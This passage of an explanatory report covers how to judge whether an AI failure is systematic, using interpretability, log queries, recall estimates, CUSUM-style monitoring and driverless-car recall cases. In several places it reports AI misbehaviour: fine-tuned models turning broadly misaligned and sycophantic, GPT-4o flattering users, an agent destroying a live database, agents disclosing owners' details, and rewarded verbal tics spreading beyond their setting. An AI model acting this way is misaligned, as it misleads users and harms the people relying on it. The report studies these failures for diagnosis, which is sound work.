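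Steering a feature strongly enough can produce or prevent a behaviour through a different mechanism from the one involved in the incident. Similarly, a change that fixes the failure during a replay does not necessarily show where the failure began. Claims about the original cause are safer when modest steering changes the behaviour, steering equally hard in a random direction does not, and the feature was already unusually active when the system failed.

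### Comparing good and bad answers to the same prompt

If a language model fails in only some exact reruns, the investigator gets closely matched comparisons with little extra work, because the prompt is identical and only the answers differ. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) used such pairs at OpenAI in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*.

The researchers' autoencoder typically has two million features, too many to remove one at a time, so they estimate the effect of removing each one. A feature's *attribution* is roughly how far the feature is above its average level, multiplied by how much a small increase in it would raise the log-probability of the answer. The researchers subtract the score for the good answer from the score for the bad one and average the difference over many pairs, so features that merely reflect the topic of the prompt should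 mostly cancel out.

They tried this on two models. One had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health advice, and the other sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. They used 35 pairs of answers for the first model and 148 for the second, then steered with the 100 highest-scoring features in each case. Many of these features reduced the bad behaviour when suppressed, or caused it in a separate, well-behaved model when strengthened. Choosing features by attribution found more such features than choosing the ones whose activity differed most between the bad model and the well-behaved one.

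The same feature ranked first in both cases. It responds to provocative, over-the-top language, and strengthening it increased misalignment by 53% and unwarranted endorsement by 40%. Users would see dangerous advice and excessive agreement as separate failures, and a company might well record them as unrelated incidents. Examining the model's internal representations can give the first sign that they are related.

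The method still needs dozens of pairs in which the same behaviour appears, drawn from several prompts. Repeated runs of one incident supply pairs from only one prompt, and a feature that separates them may be specific to that prompt. The nearby cases found in a perturbation search are a natural source of pairs from other prompts.

### A web agent that invents buttons

Matching is much harder for agents. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) examined a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as it navigated live websites. At each step, the software gave the model a list of the actions available on the page. The researchers counted any action that wasn't on the list as a hallucination. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the site of the car dealer CarMax, the model tried to type into a search box that wasn't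 on the list, although it could have clicked "Shop". Over 300 tasks, 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were hallucinations.

A linear probe predicted these failures with an AUC of 0.80 from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The researchers steered the model away from the probe's "hallucination" direction as it began to name a page element. This corrected 85% of hallucinations and turned 7% of valid actions into hallucinations. The percentages are consistent with 35 of 41 hallucinations and 9 of 129 valid actions, so the test was small. Doubling the steering strength corrected no hallucinations and spoiled 97% of the valid actions.

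So the direction affects the failure, but it is not purely a representation of hallucination. Presenting the same actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a common data format, lowered the correction rate to 58%. A cosmetic software update could therefore make this signature much less useful to an investigator.

Attempts to find the responsible part of the network did worse. The best of several dozen combinations of components corrected only 8.9% of hallucinations. Patching showed that the list of actions mattered. When the researchers scrambled the model's representation of the list, the average probability that it would write "Search" fell to 0.33, compared with 0.67 or more when they scrambled the task description or the start of the page element's name. But they couldn't tell which property of the list caused the hallucinations. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used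 the same page element earlier, and it could recover the name from its history even when the list was scrambled. The ten autoencoder features that differed most between hallucinated and valid actions mostly had no evident connection to the behaviour.

Standard patching copies activations between two runs that differ in only one respect. The agent's real failures and successes came from different pages, tasks and histories, so the researchers tried to make pairs by deleting the action that a successful run had chosen and rerunning the model. The model hallucinated in only 38% of these cases. The paired runs also diverged quickly. One step later, they chose the same page element only 28% of the time, and their pages shared only about half their words, so patching from then on would no longer test a single difference.

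Restoring one saved state many times might work better, because any failed and successful continuations would share the same page and history up to that point. This matches them well enough to study a failure that happens in one step, but not one that builds up over twenty steps.

### Shortcuts in medical images

An image model can learn a *shortcut*, a feature that goes with the diagnosis in the training images but has nothing to do with the disease. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams trained networks to recognise the disease on chest X-rays, often with positive images from one source and negative images from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found that such networks did very well on new images from the same sources and much worse on images from other hospitals. The networks had partly learned to use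 the lettering on the images and the way patients were positioned.

Researchers first looked for features the model might be using as shortcuts. They used *saliency maps*, which highlight the pixels that most influence the result, and a second network that altered images to make them look positive or negative. The next step in such an investigation is to edit only the suspected shortcut. If swapping the letter that marks the patient's left side changes the diagnosis for many patients, the model uses the letter, and the defect is systematic.

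A network can use shortcuts that a radiologist cannot see. *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (Hill, Koback and Schilling, 2024) describes networks trained to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided beer or refried beans. The networks reached AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for refried beans, although a knee contains no direct evidence of either. They were using other differences between the patients and images.

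A saliency map alone would be a poor guide here. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) point out in *Driving the Wrong Way* that, for driving models, such a map shows which parts of an image the model uses but not what it represents there. A bright patch over a lung could mean the model responded to a tumour or to the image grain of a particular scanner. Some maps also hardly depend on what the model has learned. When Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced trained weights with random ones in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, some popular methods still produced similar maps. A map that highlights the expected organ can therefore reassure an investigator without good reason.

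### Driving models

Nobody appears to have published an analysis that traces a real crash to a driving model's internal representations. The closest work is on general behaviour. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on a small planning model that uses one front camera. They edited the camera image, for instance by changing a traffic light or adding a stop sign, without changing the car's speed history or route. Some features responded to the edits, and strengthening individual features changed the planned braking and steering in predictable ways.

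An investigator could make the same edits to the recording of a crash if the manufacturer provided the weights. But a feature that seems to mean "pedestrian ahead" might instead mean that the car was already slowing down. In this model, the image accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features directly and another 18.5% in combination with the route and recent motion. The remaining two-thirds came from the route and motion alone.

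Motzkus and Bernhard suppressed features associated with errors in several driving models, and the models' benchmark scores for avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights improved. This supports the claim that the models use those features, at least in benchmark scenes.

### A good signature that flags mostly successes

Suppose an investigator finds a signature that appears in 90% of failures and only 5% of successes, and that the system fails once in 10,000 cases. In a million cases, the numbers come out like this:

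| | Signature present | Signature absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Successes | 49,995 | 949,905 | 999,900 |

The signature flags 50,085 cases, of which 90, or about one in 557, are failures. For at least half of the flagged cases to be failures, the signature would have to appear in no more than about one in 11,000 successes.

Research papers often make signatures look better than this because they test on equal numbers of failures and successes, as Tyagi and Heimersheim did. In such a test, the share of failures would be 5,000 times higher than in real use, so 95% of the cases flagged by this same signature would be failures.

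It would still be useful for searching records. A reviewer who reads only the flagged cases would find one failure in every 557 cases, instead of one in every 10,000, and would miss one failure in ten. But it would be a poor basis for blocking actions automatically, and a worse one for altering them. In the web study, steering corrected 85% of failures but also spoiled 7% of successes. At those rates, if one action in 10,000 were a failure, steering would spoil about 820 good actions for each failure it prevented.

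The signature is 18 times more common in failures than in successes, which helps predict which cases will fail. But this figure is not the likelihood ratio for a systematic defect. To judge whether the failures share a cause, the investigator has to consider how easily the same search would have found an equally good signature if they had no common cause.

### Controls

It is often very easy to find unusually active features by chance, because the search covers so many candidates. The autoencoder in the web study had 131,072 features. If each is unusually active in one case in 1,000, an ordinary success has about 131 unusually active features, and so would an incident with nothing special about it. As with a perturbation search, the investigator should therefore repeat the search on matched successes, which are cases of similar length and content that went well.

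In a control task, the investigator tests a probe by training another of the same kind to predict arbitrary labels. If this second probe does about as well as the first did on the real labels, the first probe's success is no evidence that the model represents the distinction. *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025) used this test on its probes for kinds of text, and they outperformed the control probes.

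*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes repeating the whole method on networks with randomised weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which careless statistics found "activity" in a dead fish. If *k* of *B* randomised networks give results at least as good as the real network's, the p-value is (1 + *k*)/(*B* + 1). For example, if none of 99 randomised networks does as well as the real one, the p-value is 0.01.

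The signature then has to work on incidents that weren't used to find it. Failed reruns of the same incident can't test this because they share nearly everything, so a probe can learn to recognise the incident instead of the failure. Aghzal and colleagues kept all the steps of each task together in either the training set or the test set, and Motzkus and Bernhard tested their probes on entire drives held out from training. After a first incident, there may be no second one to hold out, in which case the best available replacement is a set of failures from the perturbation search that differ from the incident in several ways.

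The investigator should also choose the test before looking at the results. A language model has dozens of layers and thousands of token positions, so some will look good by chance. *Why2Speak* chooses the layer using only the training data, and Munigety wrote down beforehand which results would show that a feature was necessary, merely contributed or had no effect.

For the deleted database, the written test might have two requirements. The "test system" signature must appear in at least seven of ten new failures and at most one of ten matched successes, and removing it must prevent at least half of the failures while a random change of the same size does not. If the signature passes, the failures very probably share a mechanism. If it doesn't, the investigator has ruled out one explanation, but the failure may still be systematic. In the web study, for example, the autoencoder features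 provided no useful information about a model that hallucinated in a third of its actions.

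## Searching records and watching for recurrences

Reruns, perturbation searches and probes all examine a system under conditions that an investigator has set up. To find out whether the failure recurs in real use, investigators have to search existing records for earlier cases and monitor future use. Searching records may take only days, but it depends on what the logs contain. Monitoring can record exactly what investigators need, but they have to wait for more failures.

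### Turning the incident into a query

The agent in the previous section may have deleted the company's live database because it mistook the live system for a test copy. If that is the suspected cause, the search should cover every session in which the agent ran a destructive command on a live system without first checking which system it was on. Some of those sessions will have ended harmlessly, perhaps because the agent lacked permission to delete anything. A search for deleted live databases would find only disasters, most of which the company already knows about.

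Logs don't record mistaken beliefs, so the query has to rely on evidence such as the command, the database address and the absence of an earlier check. A person or a language model then reads the matching sessions. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automated both steps for 252,557 sessions with the agents Claude Code and OpenClaw. A strong language model turns a description of the behaviour into a small program that scans the logs for tool errors, command arguments, keywords and the order of events. A cheaper model then reads only the candidates the program finds. On average, a successful query scanned about 128,000 sessions, passed 706 candidates to the cheaper model and kept 40 cases.

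The first version of a query often needs revision. The query is probably too broad if the second model rejects most candidates, and may be too narrow if there are hardly any candidates. The first query worked for three of nine behaviours outside the system's prepared catalogue, and a revised query worked for five more. In a test on three behaviours using the same amount of computing, this method found an average of 57 confirmed sessions, compared with 37 for a keyword filter and 17 for a model that read sessions directly.

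The system is meant for building tests and stops at 50, so the 40 cases are not a count of recurrences. Two human annotators both confirmed the behaviour in only 84 of 100 sampled cases. The method also can't find behaviour that leaves no distinctive trace in the logs, such as a wrong answer that looks like any other answer.

### Estimating how many cases the query missed

A query's *recall* is the share of true cases that it finds:

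recall = cases found / (cases found + cases missed)

To estimate how many cases a query missed, an investigator can read a random sample of the records it did not return, but a small sample may contain none of the missed cases. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) gives the example of a search that returns 2,000 documents, of which 1,000 are relevant, and leaves behind 100,000, of which 3,000 are relevant. The true recall is 25%. A sample of 100 from the documents left behind should contain about three relevant ones, but about 5% of the time it will contain none, and the estimated recall will then be 100%. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own searches have an incentive to keep the sample small.

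The problem is much worse for rare failures. If a query doesn't return a million of the sessions, and a random sample of 1,000 of them contains no failures, there could still be up to about 3,000 missed cases by the rule of three.

A low error rate can mislead in the same way. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) describes a check on a classifier that looked for posts in which AI agents disclosed details about their owners. Annotators read 361 posts that the classifier had passed as clean and found disclosures in six (1.7%). The paper calls missed disclosures rare on this basis. But 1.7% is the share of passed posts that contained a disclosure, not the share of disclosures that the classifier missed. At that rate, a million passed posts would contain about 17,000 missed disclosures. If the classifier had correctly flagged only 5,000 others, it would have caught about 23% of the total.

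Sampling more heavily from records that nearly matched the query helps because missed cases are more likely there, but the estimate must then correct for the uneven sampling, as in importance sampling. A second query that uses different signals also gives a way to estimate how many cases were missed. If one query finds 40 true cases, the other finds 30, and 24 appear in both, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. The two queries together found 46, so about four are missing. This assumes that the queries miss cases independently. Both will probably miss a failure that leaves little trace, and the true total will then be higher than the estimate. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses a related estimator to decide when reviewers of a large document collection can stop.

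The people who check the sample shouldn't know which records the query returned. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) compares reviewers who know the earlier labels to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's reactions. The paper argues that nobody can put a limit on the error this causes.

Classifier failures can also be mistaken for clean results. *Emergence World* (2026) describes simulated worlds of AI agents in which a classifier checked the agents' actions in batches of 50. When a request to the classifier failed, the software recorded the whole batch as free of violations. This happened to four batches in the run with Claude and four in the run with Grok. An investigator should record such batches as unread and leave them out of the exposure until somebody has checked them.

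### Counting the exposure

The number of cases means little without the number of sessions in which the failure could have happened. For example, the database agent might have run five million sessions but had permission to change a live database in only 50,000 of them. If the query finds six cases and its estimated recall is 60%, there were probably about ten. That is two per million sessions overall, but one in 5,000 sessions with that permission. A customer about to grant the permission needs the second figure.

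Recent uses can't always be counted as successes, because some failures take time to discover. A tumour that a model missed on last week's scan may not be found for months. *CGR-CUSUM* (2022) compares methods for monitoring hospitals' surgical implants. A chart that recorded only whether each implant had failed within a year generally raised alarms about a year later than charts that recorded failures as they happened.

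Companies often check only part of their traffic. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta runs classifiers on about 8,000 of its coding agents' sessions a day, or 10% of the total. That is plenty for the behaviours the paper studied, which appeared in about 29% of sessions. But a failure that occurs once in a million sessions would appear in that sample only once every 125 days on average. Finding rare failures requires a low-compute scan of every session, with people or models reading only the matches.

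### Detecting a rise from one to ten per million

Suppose a type of failure has occurred once per million uses for years. After one incident, an engineer suspects that a recent update has raised the rate to ten per million. The incident prompted the suspicion, so it can't also count as evidence in the test, and the engineer starts counting with the next use.

A simple plan is to watch the next 630,000 uses and raise an alarm if there are three or more failures. At the old rate of one per million, the expected number of failures is 0.63, and there would be three or more only 2.6% of the time. At the suspected rate of ten per million, the expected number is 6.3, and there would be three or more 95% of the time. The engineer can raise the alarm as soon as the third failure occurs, which at the suspected rate takes 300,000 uses on average.

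A smaller rise takes far longer to detect. Distinguishing two per million from one per million about as reliably takes around 17 million uses.

The evidence at any point is a likelihood ratio between the two rates. After *k* failures in *n* million uses, it is approximately:

likelihood ratio = 10ᵏ × e⁻⁹ⁿ

Three failures in 300,000 uses give a likelihood ratio of 67 to 1 in favour of the higher failure rate, and no failures give about 15 to 1 in favour of the lower one.

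This ratio compares two failure rates, so it is not the likelihood ratio for a systematic defect. A defect present since launch is already part of the background rate, and a chart of all failures will stay flat as long as people use the system in the same way. This is why the three assistants at the start had identical daily totals. To detect an old defect, the investigator has to count failures and exposure in the suspected circumstances separately from the rest.

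### Charts for continuing surveillance

The plan above tests one suspicion, but companies also want to detect increases that nobody suspects yet. Monthly counts work poorly for rare failures. If a system fails once per million uses on average and is used 100,000 times a month, about nine months in ten will have no failures, and a month with a single failure will appear to have ten times the normal rate.

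A *g chart* instead plots the number of uses between one failure and the next. *The problem with dichotomizing quality improvement measures* recommends it for anaesthesia records because the count doesn't restart every month, so a change may show up sooner. But a single short gap is weak evidence. At one failure per million uses, 1% of gaps are shorter than about 10,000 uses. An alarm that sounds for any gap that short has only a 10% chance of sounding at the first gap after the rate rises to ten per million. Waiting for several failures works much better, as in one of the charts in *Synthetic-Type Control Charts for Time-Between-Events Monitoring*. The next three failures would all fall within 436,000 uses only 1% of the time at the old rate, but 81% of the time at the new one.

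A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, updated after every use. In this example, each failure adds 2.30 points and each million clean uses subtracts 9. The total never goes below zero, and an alarm sounds when it passes a chosen limit. With a limit of 5, three failures within about 212,000 uses trigger the alarm, as do four within 468,000.

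A CUSUM chart is useful for detecting a change that comes late because its score can't fall below zero. If a system has run for 20 million uses with 20 failures, and an update then causes six more in 630,000 uses, the overall failure rate rises only from 1.0 to about 1.3 per million. On the chart, the long record of few failures before the update can't offset the new ones.

The limit determines how often the chart gives a false alarm. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) uses simulation to find the limit for an example hospital that does one operation a day and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year. According to *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026), the first major practical use of this kind of chart was in surgery, to check whether the death rate among a surgeon's patients had risen above an acceptable level.

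Checking the data repeatedly creates its own false alarms. If a company tests each week's data separately with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 93% chance of at least one in a year. *Sequential tests* set a stricter threshold in advance to allow for the repeated checks. Vaccine researchers use one called MaxSPRT, which *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* sets out step by step. At each check, it finds the failure rate that best fits the data. If that rate is above the background rate, the test calculates how much better it explains the data. For *c* failures where the background rate predicts *μ*, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is:

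*c* × ln(*c*/*μ*) − (*c* − *μ*)

Three failures where 0.3 were expected give 4.2, which corresponds to the same ratio of 67 as before. Unlike the earlier formula, this one doesn't require anyone to guess the size of the increase.

In *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, Brown and colleagues tested the method on six years of healthcare records from about eight million people, using drugs whose risks were already known. It found the known risks for four of five drugs and raised no alarm for two drugs included as negative controls. An AI company could test its own monitoring in the same way, using faults it has already diagnosed.

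### The cost of waiting

The time needed to collect 630,000 uses depends on how heavily people use the system. The usage figures here are invented.

| System | Uses per day | Time for 630,000 uses | Average time to the third failure at ten per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular chatbot | 10,000,000 | 1.5 hours | 43 minutes |
| Company's coding agent | 100,000 | 6 days | 3 days |
| Tumour detector in a hospital group | 1,000 | 21 months | 10 months |

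However quickly the alarm comes, it requires three more failures. Waiting for them does little harm if each is a rude reply, but if each is a missed cancer, three more patients are harmed before the suspicion is confirmed. The hospital group would also need about ten months without a failure to rule out a rate of ten per million with 95% confidence.

Searching old records puts no one else at risk, so it should come first when failures are severe. Investigators can also monitor for milder events with the same cause. If, for each tumour it misses, the tumour detector gives a dangerously low score to 100 others that a radiologist then catches, the background rate of these near misses is 100 per million and the suspected rate is 1,000 per million. The same test then needs only 6,300 scans, which the hospitals would collect in about a week. This works only if near misses and real misses rise together,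 which past cases may help to show.

### How usage data located the goblins

OpenAI's models developed an odd habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. A single such metaphor would look like a harmless accident of word choice. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit through usage records. A safety researcher had come across a few examples and asked for the words to be included in a study of verbal tics. The check showed that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52% after the release of GPT-5.1, though these numbers did not seem alarming at the time.

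After the habit grew stronger with GPT-5.4, OpenAI looked at where it occurred. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other ChatGPT responses. This breakdown by personality pointed to a cause, whereas a chart of total mentions could only have shown that something had changed.

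The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which could also have explained the breakdown, so OpenAI compared training outputs for the same tasks with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of datasets. During training, mentions of creatures also rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions as in samples with them, so the habit had spread beyond the setting in which OpenAI rewarded it.

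OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell. GPT-5.5 never had it but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, because GPT-5.5's training had started before OpenAI found the cause. An investigator who looked only at the usage data might have concluded that removing the personality would solve the problem.

The case also shows how a query can be too narrow or too broad. A search for goblins and gremlins would have missed the raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons that OpenAI later identified as part of the same pattern. Adding "frog" would have brought in mostly legitimate uses of the word.

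### Three faults that looked like one vague decline

Clusters of failures are harder to see when several faults overlap. The three changes behind the spring 2026 complaints about Claude Code affected different users. On March 4, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning for users who kept the default setting. On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept clearing old reasoning after an idle hour. On April 16, a new instruction to write shorter answers made the agent worse at programming. Together, these changes looked like a broad and inconsistent decline.

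Ordinary testing missed the faults for different reasons. The tests run before release showed no harm from the instruction about shorter answers, and only a broader set run during the investigation revealed a 3% drop. An unrelated change in how the program displayed its reasoning suppressed the idle-session bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic's staff did not see it when they tested the public version. Anthropic says it was able to find the problems because users sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples.

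Anthropic could have separated the faults using complaints alone if it had grouped them by software version, settings and time since the session was last active, then compared the number of complaints in each group with the number of requests. Anthropic's account does not give the share of requests that each change affected, so outsiders can't work out the failure rates.

### When the count changes but the failure rate doesn't

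Publicity can produce a convincing false alarm. If users report 2% of failures before a newspaper article and 20% afterwards, reports rise tenfold even though the system has not changed. The monitoring methods above would reliably mistake this for a rise in failures. Scanning stored logs avoids the problem because the same query runs on the periods before and after the article. If only reports are available, the investigator can check whether complaints about unrelated faults have also increased.

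Better record-keeping has a similar effect. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes how researchers tested a new US monitoring system on an older whooping-cough vaccine known to cause more seizures than its replacement. The system appeared to show the opposite because recorded seizure rates had risen over the years, most likely as a result of better data collection.

User feedback can even make a failure look like a success. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the small group who tried the update beforehand seemed to like it. A monitor based on thumbs-down votes could therefore have shown an improvement. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, and the company went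 ahead with the update.

Duplicate and false reports both inflate the count. One failure may be reported in a support ticket, a social-media post and a news story. According to *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, counting an event that later turns out not to be real increases a sequential test's risk of a false alarm, but adding a genuine event late does not. An investigator can therefore leave out a doubtful report until someone confirms it.

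Changes to the software during the count can make the total meaningless. When Nanda and colleagues compared two models in Meta's coding agent, failures to follow instructions fell from 18.7% of sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.2% with Claude Opus 4.5, but endless loops rose from 2.2% to 3.6%. A count that combined sessions from both models would not give the failure rate of either. Each version needs its own count, although this makes rare failures even slower to detect. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a fixed baseline may be inadequate for agents that learn or drift in use.

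Several failures may also come from a single user or site. If a customer retries the same broken request ten times, the ten failures aren't independent, so the formulas above would greatly overstate the evidence for a general rise. The cluster can still be good evidence of a persistent cause. If 100 customers use a system equally and failures occur at random, three failures will all fall on the same customer only one time in 10,000. The cause may be the customer's configuration or a kind of request that others will make later. Repeating the customer's requests under a standard configuration can help distinguish the two.

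### What incident databases can supply

When an organisation's own logs contain no similar failure, public databases may show that it has happened elsewhere. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which McGregor (2020) introduced in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* with more than 1,000 reports from the popular, trade and academic press. It groups reports of the same event, so 18 reports about the Boeing 737 MAX crashes count as one incident. This avoids double counting, but the database still covers only what journalists and others choose to write about. McGregor treats the number of reports as a sign of public interest and notes that heavily covered incidents tend to be more damaging or more sensational.

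McGregor also hoped that researchers could use the database to show how the rate of incidents in a field such as policing changes over time. The database can count published incidents, but calculating a rate also requires data on how often police forces use AI, which it doesn't record. Aviation is a better model because the 81-fold fall in deaths since 1970 that McGregor cites is adjusted for the number of miles passengers flew.

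Newer proposals leave much of this gap unfilled. The reporting template from Sidhu and colleagues covers the model version, the dates and the number of people affected, but not how often people used the system. The databases also differ in what they include. Some include events that nearly caused harm, while the European Union's AI Act requires reports only of serious incidents in which harm occurred. Aviation and other mature fields routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

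Automatic detection isn't enough by itself. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Automatic sorting of public reports is unreliable too. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) tested a classifier that assigned language-model incidents to ten security categories. For some categories, it was wrong more often than right. Its estimated precision for one category was 13%, meaning that about 87 of every 100 incidents it placed in that category would belong elsewhere.

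A database entry is most useful as a lead. One well-documented case with the same model, settings and suspected cause is strong evidence that the failure was not unique to one user, and its description may suggest better terms for searching the investigator's own logs. Finding no matching entry is very weak evidence that the failure was a one-off, because most failures never reach the press.

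## Driverless cars: from one event to a recall

A US company that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. The report includes a dated account of how the company found the defect, so driverless car recalls provide a rare public record of how companies judge whether a failure will recur. In a software recall, the company usually sends an update to its own fleet. All cars with the same software share its defects, so one car's failure is evidence about the whole fleet.

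### Tempe, 2018: a flaw visible in one log

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate, asked Uber to play back the recorded sensor data. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 44 mph for most of the period it covers.

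| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
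| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane |

The software used an object's type and previous positions to predict where it would go. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it ignored the positions recorded before the change. It also treated unknown objects as stationary and generally expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane. None of its predictions had the woman crossing the road, although she was doing so the whole time.

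The log of this one crash contains more than half a dozen repetitions of the flaw, one for each time the software changed the pedestrian's classification. These repetitions were not a coincidence, because the same rule applied to every object on every drive. The car reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. In ISO 21448 terms, the flaw was a functional insufficiency, and a pedestrian whom the software could not classify consistently was part of the triggering condition.

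A second rule made matters worse by delaying braking for one second whenever avoiding a collision required harder braking than the software allowed. Uber included the delay because it was worried about false alarms. If the danger remained after that second and the permitted braking could not prevent the collision, the software only sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. In this crash, the delay began 1.2 seconds before the impact. The software would have responded the same way in any similar emergency.

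Examining the system's design gave much stronger evidence that the failure would recur than the fleet's record could have. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and one fatal crash in 50,000 trips is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in two million to one in 9,000. None of the fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode involved a car hitting a pedestrian, although operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. If an operator took over in time, there would be no crash to count, so the record reflected the operators as well as the software.

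The design does not show how often the flaw would hurt someone. To estimate that, Uber could have searched the recordings of those 50,000 trips for people the software kept reclassifying as they walked towards the car's path.

Two companies simulated the crash afterwards, but neither simulation tested the flaw in isolation. Uber used a September 2018 version of its software, which recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and braked in time. Uber's fixes included keeping an object's history when its classification changed and allowing for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Because the new version classified the pedestrian correctly so early, the simulation hardly tested what happens when the classification keeps changing. The NTSB's account of the simulation also mentions no comparison run with the original software.

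Volvo, which built the car, tested its own emergency braking by simulating 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and angle. That braking was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. Assuming its sensors worked perfectly, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. This suggests a second safeguard could have prevented the death, but it is not evidence of how often Uber's software would fail.

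The NTSB found that the "probable cause" was the operator looking at a phone instead of the road, and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing causes. An attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, but the software flaw would have remained, perhaps unnoticed.

### Two collisions with the same pickup

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A driverless Waymo car approached from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody.

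Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to a wrong prediction of how the pickup would move. The error could arise when a towed vehicle stayed at an angle to the towing vehicle instead of following directly behind it.

The second collision was a natural repetition of the first, and in one respect a better test than an exact rerun. Replaying the first car's recording would probably have repeated the mistake whether it was systematic or one-off, as with the missed tumour. The second car approached at a different moment, with its own sensor data, and failed too. Suppose a systematic defect would make a car hit such a pickup only one time in ten, while a one-off error had a chance of one in 10,000. The second collision would still be 1,000 times as likely with a systematic defect as with a one-off error.

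Waymo does not say how many of its cars passed the pickup safely, so the failure rate in that situation is unknown. Both collisions involved the same truck and the same badly placed pickup, so they don't show how the cars would respond to other ways of towing a vehicle. Waymo describes the defect more generally than the two events alone would support, so it must have done further analysis, but the report does not describe any replay or simulation.

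Waymo called such encounters "exceptionally rare" but gave no figure. Even if they are rare, the failure could be systematic, as with the assistant that always fails on one rare request. Waymo updated all 444 affected cars between December 20 and January 12. It filed the recall in February, after discussing the collisions with NHTSA five times.

### Cruise: estimating recurrence from one event

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked them into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked hard but also hit the pedestrian. It stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian forward.

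After any collision, one part of Cruise's software decided whether the car should stay where it was or move out of traffic. The decision depended on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case, the software misclassified the impact as a side collision and ordered the car to pull over. Cruise found that the same mistake could happen after a collision with any pedestrian low on the ground in front of the car.

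Cruise had no second event to compare with the first. It spent about three weeks searching its past driving data and simulating similar circumstances, then estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. The estimate appears in Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which is attached to the company's official form, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), but not in the form itself.

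Cruise could not have produced such a range by counting a single event. It presumably estimated how often similar circumstances arise and how often the software fails in them, then multiplied the two. It did not publish either estimate, the number of similar cases it found, or the number of simulations it ran, so outsiders can't check the result or tell why it spans a factor of ten. Cruise also stated that the updated software would have kept the car still on October 2, but it did not describe the test.

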